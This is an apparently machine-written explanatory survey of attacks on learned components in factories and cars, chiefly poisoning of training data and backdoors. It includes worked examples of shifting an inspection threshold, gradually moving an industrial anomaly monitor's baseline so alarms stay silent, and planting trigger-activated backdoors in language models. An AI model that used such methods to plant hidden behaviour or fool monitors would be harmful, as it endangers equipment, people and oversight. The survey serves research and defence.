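# Manipulating AI in factories and vehicles: poisoned training data, hidden behaviour and physical harm

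## Learned components in factories and vehicles, and how they can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learned its behaviour from data. Its early targets were spam filters and computer worm detectors, where a successful attack let spam or a worm through. In factories and vehicles, a learned model can control a robot arm or a steering wheel, so an attack can cause physical damage. An attacker can tamper with the model's training data, the model itself, or what its sensors pick up.

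The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a reference vocabulary for the field as voluntary guidance. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Training and use

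A model is a function f with adjustable numbers θ, called parameters or weights. It takes an input x, such as a photograph or a minute of sensor readings, and returns an output y, such as a label, a forecast or a movement. In supervised learning, developers collect N examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer, or label. A training algorithm runs the inputs through f, measures the gap between outputs and labels with a loss function, changes θ slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times. The developers then test the model on examples they held back from training, and save θ in a file.

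In use, also called inference or deployment, the machine feeds f new, unlabelled inputs, and θ normally stays fixed. The rule that separates a cracked part from a sound one comes from training rather than from an engineer, and it is spread across θ, so no one can simply read it off. If some of the training examples are false, training fits θ to those too.

Some models can learn without labels. An anomaly detector, for example, can learn normal sensor readings and raise an alarm when new readings depart from them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and keeps those that earn a reward. Training also often continues after a plant starts running, because signals drift over time and operators retrain their detectors on readings from normal operation. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this retraining to feed false readings into the next version.

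### From sensing to motion

A robot arm and a car go through roughly the same steps. Sensors produce raw data, a perception step turns it into a description of the surroundings, a planning step chooses an action, and a controller converts the action into commands for motors or brakes. Learned models can perform any of these steps, with conventional code handling the rest.

Factories use learned components at several distances from the equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners in six more countries, sorts typical uses by their level in the Purdue model. This standard map of a plant runs from level 0 (sensors and motors) to level 5 (the business network). At level 1, small industrial computers each regulate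 a single process or line, and some run compact pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or hold the process in a known safe state. Models at level 2 check supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. Models at level 3 predict maintenance needs from the plant's archive of readings. CISA places large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, away from the machinery. The level matters to an attacker because a person usually reviews an alert or maintenance forecast before anything moves, while a model at level 1 can sit inside the control loop.

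*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a maker of disposable gas lighters that replaced manual inspection with cameras and an image model, which locates misaligned parts, surface cracks and assembly defects as the lighters pass. It also describes a maintenance model for industrial presses that learned from three years of readings (current, hydraulic oil level, pressure, motor speed, temperature) and predicted failures up to a month ahead. Many anomaly detectors are autoencoders, networks that compress a set of readings and then rebuild it. They rebuild familiar readings well, so a large rebuilding error suggests that something has changed. Robots may run a learned policy, a model that maps what the robot senses to its next movement. Developers often train such policies in simulation, and Chigullapally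 and colleagues warn that an arm that works flawlessly there may misjudge its grip on the factory floor. This failure can happen without an attacker, which is one reason deliberate manipulation can be hard to tell from an ordinary fault.

The classical design in vehicles is a pipeline of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes in order. Perception detects and classifies objects, finds the drivable area and estimates the position and speed of other road users. Prediction forecasts where those road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning then plans a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Sign recognition and lane detection are part of perception, while lane keeping uses the detected lane to steer.

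A newer design, end-to-end driving, replaces the modules with one learned system or trains them together. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), this design has fewer components and avoids the hard work of maintaining the connections between modules. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term, a system with recognisable internal parts still counts as end-to-end if its training centres on the final driving behaviour. The latest variants add language. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements, and the versions for cars predict the car's path. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names two, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1, which combine fast reactive control with slower step-by-step reasoning for rare or complicated scenes.

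A car's design affects how much an attack experiment proves. In a modular car, later modules may correct, ignore or pass on a misread sign. An end-to-end system offers fewer places to check for errors, but failing to recognise one object correctly need not change the car's path either. A high success rate against a sign classifier therefore does not establish how often the same attack would change a car's behaviour. *AD²* (2026) reports that most attack studies have targeted single tasks such as object or lane detection, while work on end-to-end systems is recent and often assumes that the attacker has complete access to the model.

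### Theft, wrong behaviour and no useful behaviour

NIST's taxonomy separates three kinds of violation. A privacy compromise leaks information, such as the training data or the model's parameters. An integrity violation makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants. An availability breakdown stops people or processes that depend on the model from getting timely and reliable service.

A competitor who copies the lighter line's inspection model has committed theft, but the line runs as before. An attacker who makes the model pass lighters with a certain crack, while it judges all others correctly, has compromised its integrity. If the model rejects so many sound lighters that the staff switch it off, the factory has lost availability. Delay can have the same effect. Chigullapally and colleagues note that when an image model runs more slowly than the line, the line may skip inspections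 and let defective products through. NIST lists energy-latency attacks, which increase a model's computation time and energy use, among the threats to availability.

Integrity and availability attacks are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of industrial attack detectors as an availability attack, but they describe a detector that raises no alarm during a real attack, which most plant operators would see as wrong behaviour.

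An attacker who steals a model by reconstructing it can then design more precise poisoning and evasion attacks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) review 101 studies in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*. They treat model extraction alongside poisoning and evasion, and stress that attacks on control systems may cause physical damage as well as compromise data. CISA uses "security" for information and information systems, and "safety" for physical safety. It warns that manipulated data, models or deployment software can also defeat safety measures, though a separate safety function, such as an emergency stop, may still halt the machine when its main control fails.

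### Three points of entry

An attacker can attack a learned component through its training data, through the model file or the process that produces it, or through the scene or signal that the finished model receives. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same division for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. The table matches each of these routes to NIST's terms.

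| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | NIST's name for the capability | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Examples, their labels, or both | Training data control | Data poisoning, including label poisoning; backdoors |
| Model file or training process | Parameters, training code, or a supplier's pre-trained model | Model control; source code control | Model poisoning; backdoors |
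| Scene or signal at run time | Objects in view, sensor readings | Testing data control | Evasion attacks; setting off a backdoor |

"Testing data" is a slightly misleading name, since it covers whatever the model receives in use, including the view through a windscreen. NIST's list for predictive models has two more entries, query access and label limit. With query access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the model's outputs. A label limit restricts the attacker, who can supply training examples but not their labels.

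Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model makes errors the attacker wants. The attacker needs no contact with the machine. Access to a labelling contractor or a shared dataset may be enough, and the attacker can have left long before the model goes into service.

Attackers can also target the model file, which cleaning the training data does not protect. Developers commonly take a pre-trained model published by someone else and adapt it to their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Abbasi and colleagues review attacks in which a backdoor in the published model survives fine-tuning. They also cover attacks on the device's memory, where changing a single bit of a stored parameter can activate or implant a backdoor.

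In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input at run time, for example with a sticker on a road sign or a false reading on a sensor line. Models that process language are also vulnerable in another way. They receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text they were only supposed to read can act as a command. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and covers it in the generative AI half of its taxonomy, under a capability it names resource control. Both halves of the taxonomy therefore apply to a language-model planner in a car.

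Backdoors usually require two of these entries, one to plant the behaviour and another to show the trigger to the working machine. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. Abbasi and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include some run-time attacks that don't touch the training, which NIST's terminology classes as evasion.

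### Threat models

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can access and wants.

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. NIST regards this as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. Keeping a model's details secret gives only limited protection. Against image classifiers, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, design an attack against it, and use that attack on the real target. The query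 figure assumes that the attacker can submit inputs to the model, but someone outside a plant may have no way to submit any to its inspection camera.

A contractor who labels photographs for the lighter factory might want one kind of crack to pass inspection. He knows the product and the defect categories and can change the labels in his own batches, but he has never seen the model. A stranger at a roadside might want passing cars to misread a sign. She can put a sticker on the sign but cannot touch the training data, so safeguards on the dataset that might stop the contractor would not stop her.

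### Three measures

Experiments on these attacks report three standard numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. If a developer trains a sign-recognition model on 50,000 images and the attacker supplied 500 of them, the rate is 1%. Clean performance is how well the model does when no attack or trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of attacked trials in which the model makes the error the attacker intended.

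Suppose this model contains a backdoor whose trigger is a small yellow square. It gives the right answer on 990 of 1,000 ordinary images, but the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 95 of 100 images with the square.

- Clean performance: 990 / 1,000 = 99%
- Attack success rate: 95 / 100 = 95%

The two results come from different images, so neither limits the other. A model without a backdoor could also score 990 out of 1,000, with an attack success rate near zero, and the ordinary test could not distinguish it from the backdoored model. Mixing all 1,100 images together would lower the backdoored model's accuracy to about 90%, but the tester would need triggered images, and so would already have to know or guess the trigger. Triggers that appear in the ordinary test by chance are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If one test image in a thousand happened to show a yellow square, expected accuracy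 would drop by about 0.1 percentage points, less than the random variation of about 0.3 points in a sample of 1,000 images.

Vassilev and colleagues observe that standard metrics such as accuracy usually reveal poisoning aimed at availability, because it degrades the model's overall performance. Narrower attacks leave those metrics intact. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting how much an attack changes the model's performance on clean data, since a smaller change means a stealthier attack.

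A model may give the attacker's answer by ordinary mistake, so the attack success rate should be compared with how often an unattacked model gives that answer on the same triggered images. Images that truly belong to the attacker's chosen class should be excluded, or correct answers will be counted as successes. The rate is also uncertain when there are few trials. A result of 95 successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%, and an experiment with ten runs of a physical robot leaves a much wider range.

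## Poisoning training data to bias a model

Data poisoning works because training fits a model to false examples as readily as to true ones. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà and Grosse, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on it from the previous 15 years. Researchers usually describe the attack as one optimisation problem inside another.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker first chooses some of the training examples. The developer then trains the model on the whole set without knowing which examples are false. The attacker judges the finished model by how well it makes the intended errors. Because the attacker controls only the data, they have to guess how the examples they choose will affect the model during the developer's training.

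Let D be the honest data, P the poisoned examples, L the developer's loss function and S the attacker's score. The attacker's problem is then:

Choose P to maximise S(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D ∪ P means the two sets together. The inner problem, minimising L, is ordinary training, and the outer problem, maximising S, is the attack. An attacker who relabels existing examples moves them out of D and into P, and the poisoning rate limits the size of P. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same formulation for an attacker who can only add examples.

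Nobody solves this exactly for a large neural network, because scoring a single candidate P means training the whole network. Attackers use shortcuts instead, and the simplest is to give real examples wrong labels without any optimisation. Jagielski and colleagues compared this with two methods that also adjust the pixels, on a model that classifies faces by gender. When training changed only the model's last layer, wrong labels alone raised the error on the targeted groups by 8.4 percentage points on average. A quick method, which treats training as one small step and picks the pixels that make this step most harmful, took about 40 seconds and raised the error by 15.5 points. A method that estimates each example's influence more carefully took 5.4 hours and raised it by 38.6 points.

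The advantage disappeared when training changed all 134 million parameters. Wrong labels alone then raised the error by 23.5 points, while the quick method raised it by 18.2 and the careful one was too slow to run. An attacker who uses no mathematics can therefore do about as well as a sophisticated one, at least against a large model of this type.

### A worked example: the crack-length limit

Suppose an inspection model learns one number, the crack length above which it rejects a part. It sets this limit midway between the average crack lengths of the good and defective parts in its training data. The developer has 100 good parts averaging 1.0 mm and 100 defective parts averaging 3.0 mm, so the limit is 2.0 mm. An attacker wants parts with longer cracks to pass.

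| What the attacker does | Mean of parts labelled good | Mean of parts labelled defective | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.0 mm | 3.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Relabels 20 random defective parts as good | 1.33 mm | 3.0 mm | 2.17 mm |
| Relabels 20 defective parts averaging 2.2 mm as good | 1.2 mm | 3.2 mm | 2.2 mm |
| Adds 20 real defective parts of 5.0 mm, correctly labelled | 1.0 mm | 3.33 mm | 2.17 mm |

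In the second row, the good class has 120 parts with a mean of (100 × 1.0 + 20 × 3.0) / 120 = 1.33 mm. The defective class has lost 20 parts, but its mean stays at about 3.0 mm because they were chosen at random. In the third row, the good mean rises less, to (100 × 1.0 + 20 × 2.2) / 120 = 1.2 mm. However, the defective class has lost its shortest cracks, so its mean rises to (100 × 3.0 − 20 × 2.2) / 80 = 3.2 mm. The resulting limit is higher than with random relabelling.

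Both relabelling attacks have a poisoning rate of 10%, but one is more harmful, so the rate alone doesn't determine the harm. The more harmful attack is also harder to notice, because a reviewer who sees a 2.2 mm crack labelled "good" may think the label was a borderline judgement.

A shift of 0.2 mm can affect many borderline parts. If the defective cracks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.57 mm, the 20 shortest of the 100 average about 2.2 mm. The model would then miss about 4% of defective parts with the unpoisoned limit and about 8% with the poisoned one. The higher limit also wrongly rejects fewer good parts, which partly offsets the effect of the extra missed defects on overall accuracy.

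Adding correctly labelled data weakens this attack. With 1,000 good and 1,000 defective parts, relabelling 20 random defective parts would move the limit only to about 2.02 mm.

### What the attacker wants to go wrong

Poisoning attacks differ in which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Most research has focused on two extremes, according to *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023). Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls an availability attack, aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning aims at specific inputs the attacker already knows, such as a single photograph.

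Indiscriminate poisoning doesn't suit an attacker who wants a factory to ship bad parts, because it shows up in the developer's ordinary tests. Targeted poisoning doesn't suit them either, because they must know the exact input in advance and an inspection camera never takes quite the same picture twice. In subpopulation poisoning, which lies between the two, the attacker picks a recognisable group of inputs, such as cracks next to a weld or parts in one colour, and tries to make the model fail on that group while it works normally on everything else.

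In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example carries a correct label, so the attacker can influence the model only through the choice or content of the examples. An attacker can pursue any of these goals under this restriction. The last row of the table shows a simple case in which all 20 added parts really are defective, yet they move the limit as far as 20 false labels did.

Clean-label attackers who target image data usually alter the pixels slightly. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examines one such method, error-minimising perturbation, which adds faint noise that makes each training image too easy to fit. The model then learns the noise and little about the sign. The paper concludes that trainers can't find the changes by eye and can't inspect every image by hand.

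Clean-label attacks are less reliable than attacks that use false labels. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) say in *PoiCGAN* that clean-label attacks typically fail to reach high success rates because the altered features are too faint for the model to learn properly, while stronger changes make the attack easier to detect. Jagielski and colleagues also found low average success rates when they tested a well-known clean-label attack called Witches' Brew. They used 500 altered images, 1% of the training set, to try to make a model misclassify 30 chosen images. The attack succeeded on an average of 7% of the targets when the researchers chose them at random within a class, and 13% when the targets resembled one another. Results varied widely between attempts, and the best reached 95%.

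### Subpopulation attacks

A subpopulation attack is the clearest example of inserted bias. It causes the model to make systematic errors on one group of ordinary inputs. The attacker needs no trigger and no access to the machine once it is running.

Jagielski and colleagues, who introduced the attack, measure it with two numbers:

- Target damage = error rate on the chosen group after poisoning − error rate on it before
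- Collateral damage = the same difference for all inputs outside the group

A successful attack has high target damage and low collateral damage. Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees the developer's training data or parameters, but has a separate dataset of the same kind. In the main version, the attacker trains a network on that dataset and uses the network's internal representation to group the images into 100 clusters by similarity. The attacker then picks a cluster, gives images from it the same wrong label, and gets them into the developer's training set. Jagielski and colleagues measured the damage on new images from the same cluster, so an attack could succeed only if the model learned a general error rather than just memorising the mislabelled images.

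They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The developer had 25,000 images for training. Adding 126 false examples, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error rate on one group to 74%. When the number of false examples matched the size of the group, target damage averaged 61.6 percentage points across the five most vulnerable groups, with collateral damage of 1.3 points.

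An ordinary accuracy test would give little sign of this. If a group makes up 1% of the test images, a 74-point drop in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.74 points. With the collateral damage to other images, the total drop is about two points, which a developer could easily blame on a slightly worse training run.

The same method can harm groups of people. One attack on a model that predicts income from census data reduced its accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%.

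These figures come from the most vulnerable of about 100 groups, and many of the others were less affected. The attack is stronger when the attacker knows the developer's type of network, but it still works without that knowledge. When the researchers formed the clusters with a different network from the developer's, the target damage was smaller but still about 15 or 16 points for most groups. They suggest that an attacker could use clustering to find the street signs whose recognition is easiest to disrupt, but they did not test this.

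Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on defence. Suppose n training examples come from k separate groups, and the model decides each group's answer from that group's examples alone. The average group has n/k examples, and an attacker can change the model's answer for that group by adding about as many false ones. Under the theorem's assumptions, at most n/k false examples are enough to make the learner return its original model less than half the time. More varied data has more groups, so an attacker needs fewer false examples to target one of them. The proof only covers automatic defences. The researchers point out that a carefully labelled test set with good coverage of every group could reveal the damage, if someone thinks to include the targeted group.

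### Poisoning a steel inspection system

*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing*, presented at an IEEE conference in Granada in May 2026, is the most direct test on a factory task. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the Finnish research centre VTT trained a widely used object detection model on images from industrial steel production. They poisoned the data in two ways, by changing the annotations (label poisoning) and by changing the pictures (image poisoning).

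An object detector does more than sort images into good and bad. It draws a box around each defect and names the type, so an attacker can choose among several errors. The researchers tested three:

- Criticality: the model judges how serious a defect is wrongly.
- Size: the model finds the defect but gets its dimensions wrong.
- Missed defects: the model doesn't report the defect at all.

For a steelmaker, the first two can matter as much as the third. A plant that accepts small scratches but scraps steel with deep cracks relies on the model to tell them apart. A detector that finds every flaw can still let dangerous steel through if it labels deep cracks as scratches.

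Poisoning the labels of less than 12% of the training data could make the model badly misjudge both the size and the criticality of defects. The abstract does not list missed defects among the errors at that level of poisoning. Image poisoning had little effect on accuracy, even when the attacker altered more than half of the images in a class.

That difference makes sense because a false label causes the loss function to reward a wrong answer. If an altered image keeps its true label, the loss function still rewards the correct answer, and the defect usually remains visible in the image.

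However, the 12% is a share of all the training data, while the "more than half" is a share of one class. In a dataset with six equally large classes, half of one class would be about 8% of the total. The gap is therefore smaller than it first appears, though image poisoning did fail even when the attacker controlled most of a class's examples.

The result also covers only one detection model and one dataset, and pixel changes can take many forms. It supports putting label security first in an inspection project, but it is weaker evidence that image poisoning is harmless in general, since the clean-label attacks above sometimes work.

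### How false examples get into a dataset

Label poisoning requires access to the labels, which outside contractors often have. If ten people split a labelling job equally, each controls 10% of the labels, close to the poisoning level that did serious harm in the steel study. How often labellers abuse this access is unclear. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mention contractors as a possible way into the data used to fine-tune language models, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning public web pages.

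False labels can also look like honest mistakes. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) attributes mislabelled factory images to careless staff and poor image resolution, and proposes that quality managers set an upper limit on the mislabelling rate, beyond which automated inspection becomes less effective. Such a limit is useful against accidents but gives less protection against an attacker, who can stay below it and pick the labels that do the most damage, as in the crack example.

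Software that searches for wrong labels misses many of them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several methods on real annotation errors. One, which flags labels where the model's loss is high, found at most 41.5% of the errors, and often fewer than one in five of its warnings were correct. These methods had performed better in earlier work that mostly used artificial errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) examined objects that annotators had overlooked but a reviewer could have recovered, and found that up to 66% of them stayed undetected. Both papers deal with accidental errors, and an attacker would presumably choose ones that look more plausible.

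Attackers can also poison a model by falsifying archived sensor data if operators retrain the model on recent readings. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* mentions an industrial boiler whose mass-flow model was retrained because the way the boiler was fed varied. Often no person labels such data. A forecasting model learns to predict later readings from earlier ones, so anyone who can falsify the stored readings controls both the inputs and the answers the model learns from. An attacker can also introduce the false readings gradually, over many rounds of retraining.

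Car manufacturers collect data from vehicles they don't control. Jagielski and colleagues describe a similar situation with phones, where Google trained word-prediction models on data from Android devices, so an attacker with a few devices could inject examples. A hostile car owner's options depend on who labels the data. If the manufacturer's staff label the uploaded images, the owner is limited to a clean-label attack, by staging misleading scenes or altering the recordings. If the model learns to copy human driving, the recorded steering and braking are the labels, so the driver supplies those too. However, one car contributes only a tiny share of the relevant data in a large fleet, unless the attack targets a rare situation with few honest examples.

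### Federated learning

In federated learning, several factories train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends out the current model, each factory trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results. Because the production data stays private, nobody else can check a factory's labels.

Ahmmed, Isanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Defect Detection in Additive Manufacturing*, use the standard rule, which weights each participant by its amount of data:

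new θ = old θ − η × [(n₁/n) g₁ + (n₂/n) g₂ + … + (n_N/n) g_N]

Here N is the number of factories, nᵢ is the number of examples at factory i, and n is the total number of examples. The gradient gᵢ is the direction in which factory i's loss rises fastest, and the step size η sets how far the model moves. If every factory takes one gradient step from the same starting model, the result equals the weighted average of their separate models.

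A single participant can change the crack-length limit for every factory. Suppose five factories have 200 parts each, and four of them send a limit of 2.0 mm. If an attacker at the fifth sends 3.0 mm, the shared limit becomes (4 × 2.0 + 3.0) / 5 = 2.2 mm. To raise the shared limit to 3.0 mm, the attacker has to send 7.0 mm. In general, a participant with weight p in the average must shift its own contribution by d/p to move the average by d.

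The fifth factory can also increase its weight in the average by overstating how many parts it has. If the server accepts its claim to have 800 parts, its weight rises from 20% to 50%, and a limit of 3.0 mm is enough to bring the average to 2.5 mm. A server can look for extreme contributions or use an averaging rule that reduces their effect, so subtle attackers keep their updates close to the honest ones.

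Ahmmed and colleagues tested the attack on data from a metal 3D printer that melts titanium alloy powder with a laser. Their model used six measurements to classify the process as normal, lacking powder or lacking laser power. They divided the data into five parts to simulate five factories, then relabelled 90% of the "Normal" examples as "No Powder" in the factory whose local model was least accurate. The shared model's accuracy fell to 35.07%, barely better than guessing among three equally likely answers. When a defence excluded the malicious factory, accuracy was 98.05%.

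The damage is surprisingly large for one participant in five. The model was a simple linear classifier, and the five parts differed in size and in their mix of classes, which may have made it fragile. The reported scores also look inconsistent. The weighted F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, is normally close to accuracy, but it was only 0.80 after the recovery. The false labels pushed the model towards false alarms. Reports of missing powder during normal printing would interrupt production, and staff would soon notice. To make the model pass faulty parts as normal, an attacker would have to relabel the data in the opposite direction, which the experiment did not include.

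Liu and colleagues designed a less conspicuous attack on federated image inspection. It makes the model mistake one particular class for another, because random false labels damage the whole model and make the attack easier to detect. They use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images and a discriminator learns to judge whether an image is real and matches its label. By also training the discriminator on real images with mismatched labels, they teach the generator to produce pictures of one class when given the other's label. The attacker then adds these pictures, with their false labels, to a factory's local data.

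According to the paper, the attack's success rate was on average 83.97% higher than that of earlier methods, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. The method improves on crude label poisoning, but a drop close to that limit would be hard to miss on a production line that normally runs at 98% accuracy.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on language models of very different sizes. This challenges the idea that larger datasets are safer, which comes from measuring poisoning as a percentage, as most of these studies do.

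The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They trained each combination of model size and text amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, for 72 models in total.

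The poisoned documents were intended to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

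The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Smaller tests had similar results. In one, the trigger made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

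Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution. Another likely reason is that no clean document contains the trigger, so the clean data never contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents. The crack-length limit behaves differently because true labels on similar parts counteract every false label. Ten times as much honest data reduced the shift in the limit from 0.17 mm to 0.02 mm. Honest examples also counteract an inserted bias that works without a trigger, so an attacker should need more poisoned examples when the targeted group has more honest ones.

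The figure of 250 may therefore not carry over to cameras and controllers, for several other reasons too:

- A single document contains hundreds of gibberish tokens, and the model learns from each one. An inspection image may provide just one label or a few boxes.
- The text trigger was exactly the same every time. A physical trigger looks different from each angle and in each light, so a vision model may need more examples to learn it.
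- Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. The researchers leave open whether complex ones, such as harmful actions in a specific situation, need more data. A robot would have to learn a particular wrong movement.
- Further training may remove the backdoor. The language-switching attack slowly weakened with clean training, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a language model into a product. A robot model that starts from a pre-trained language model goes through additional training as well.

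None of this rules out a similar result for vision models, where backdoors also rely on triggers that are rare in clean data. But 250 examples, a tiny fraction of a language model's training text, would make up 12.5% of a factory inspection dataset of 2,000 images. That is roughly the share at which false labels caused serious errors in the steel study.

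## Misleading the systems that watch industrial equipment

The monitors that warn plant staff of faults and attacks often learn from the plant's own unlabelled readings. An attacker who can falsify sensor readings may be able to poison the monitor's training data or fool the monitor after training. Either method can hide a real problem or trigger a false alarm.

### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

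*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes a typical autoencoder detector, which compresses and then rebuilds the readings of several sensors over a short period. The compressed version is too small to store every reading separately, so the network has to rely on regularities, such as a tank's level rising while its inlet valve is open. When readings break those regularities, the network rebuilds them inaccurately.

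The detector measures how wrong, using two rules:

- Residual at one moment = the largest gap between a rebuilt and an actual reading, across all sensors
- Alarm = every residual in the last W moments is above a limit τ

Suppose the limit τ is 0.2 and an alarm requires three high residuals in a row (W = 3). Residuals of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.24 raise an alarm, but 0.35, 0.31 and 0.12 do not, because the last is below the limit. Requiring several high residuals in a row avoids alarms over brief spikes. Kravchik and colleagues scaled each sensor's normal range to a width of one, so a limit of 0.2 allows an error of up to a fifth of that range. A lower limit detects subtler attacks but causes more false alarms.

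### Moving "normal" a little at a time

Kravchik and colleagues assume that when operators retrain a detector to keep up with drift, they use only readings that raised no alarm. This keeps sudden attacks out of the training data, but gradual ones can still get in.

A very simple monitor shows how. It learns only the average pressure in a pipe, 5.0 bar, and raises an alarm when a reading is more than 0.3 bar above that average. An attacker wants a reading of 6.0 bar to look normal. Sending 6.0 straight away would set off the alarm, so the attacker holds the readings 0.2 bar above the current average and waits for the next retraining. If new readings have weight w in the retrained average, then:

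new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × (old average + 0.2) = old average + 0.2w

| Retrainings so far | Average if new readings replace the old (w = 1) | Average if new readings weigh one quarter (w = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 bar | 5.0 bar |
| 1 | 5.2 bar | 5.05 bar |
| 4 | 5.8 bar | 5.2 bar |
| 5 | 6.0 bar | 5.25 bar |
| 15 | – | 5.75 bar |
| 20 | – | 6.0 bar |

The average reaches 6.0 bar after 5 retrainings in one case and 20 in the other, without any reading setting off the alarm. If the plant retrains weekly, that takes five weeks or nearly five months. The attacker can strike sooner, because a reading of 6.0 bar passes once the alarm limit is above it. The limit rises above 6.0 after 4 retrainings (5.8 + 0.3 = 6.1) or 15 (5.75 + 0.3 = 6.05).

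Most real monitors also react to readings that are too low, which makes the attack harder. If this one raised an alarm at 0.3 bar below the average, a true reading of 5.0 would set it off once the average passed 5.3. The attacker would then have to keep sending false readings or be discovered. Kravchik and colleagues add to the general poisoning formula the requirements that poisoned readings raise no alarm when they arrive and that normal readings raise none afterwards. If their algorithm shifts a detector so far that normal readings set it off, it adds true readings until the false alarms stop.

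Checks across several sensors also make an attack harder, because the readings are physically related. If a tank has a base of one square metre and takes in 2 litres a second more than it lets out, its level must rise by 2 mm a second. An attacker who makes the level sensor show a rise of 3 mm a second must also falsify one of the flow meters by 1 litre a second, or the readings will conflict. An autoencoder that receives level and flow together can learn this relationship. To poison it through the level sensor alone, the attacker has to teach it a relationship that conflicts with all the unaltered data.

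### Two studies on water-plant data

It is less clear than it first seemed how much protection this gives. The early experiments used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down but working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* that if a level sensor at the plant shows more water than the tank holds, the controller keeps the pump running until the tank is empty, and the pump may burn out.

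Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to hide ten of the staged attacks by poisoning an autoencoder. They assumed an attacker who knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule and can falsify a sensor, but who can't send one value to the controller and another to the detector. They used two methods:

- Interpolation moves the readings part of the way towards the planned attack, retrains the detector and repeats. If a step would raise an alarm, it tries a smaller one.
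- Back-gradient optimisation reverses the training calculation to estimate how each poisoned reading changed the final parameters, then adjusts the reading accordingly.

Poisoning worked only for some types and sizes of attack. Most of the staged attacks were far too large to hide. In one, the false level reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest training reading was 1.0. The researchers then tried smaller versions and hid four of the ten, at sizes between 0.35 and 0.55 of the sensor's normal range. One of those four needed no poisoning, because its residual was already below the limit. When the researchers gave the detector two more related signals, poisoning failed for the other three. They concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate.

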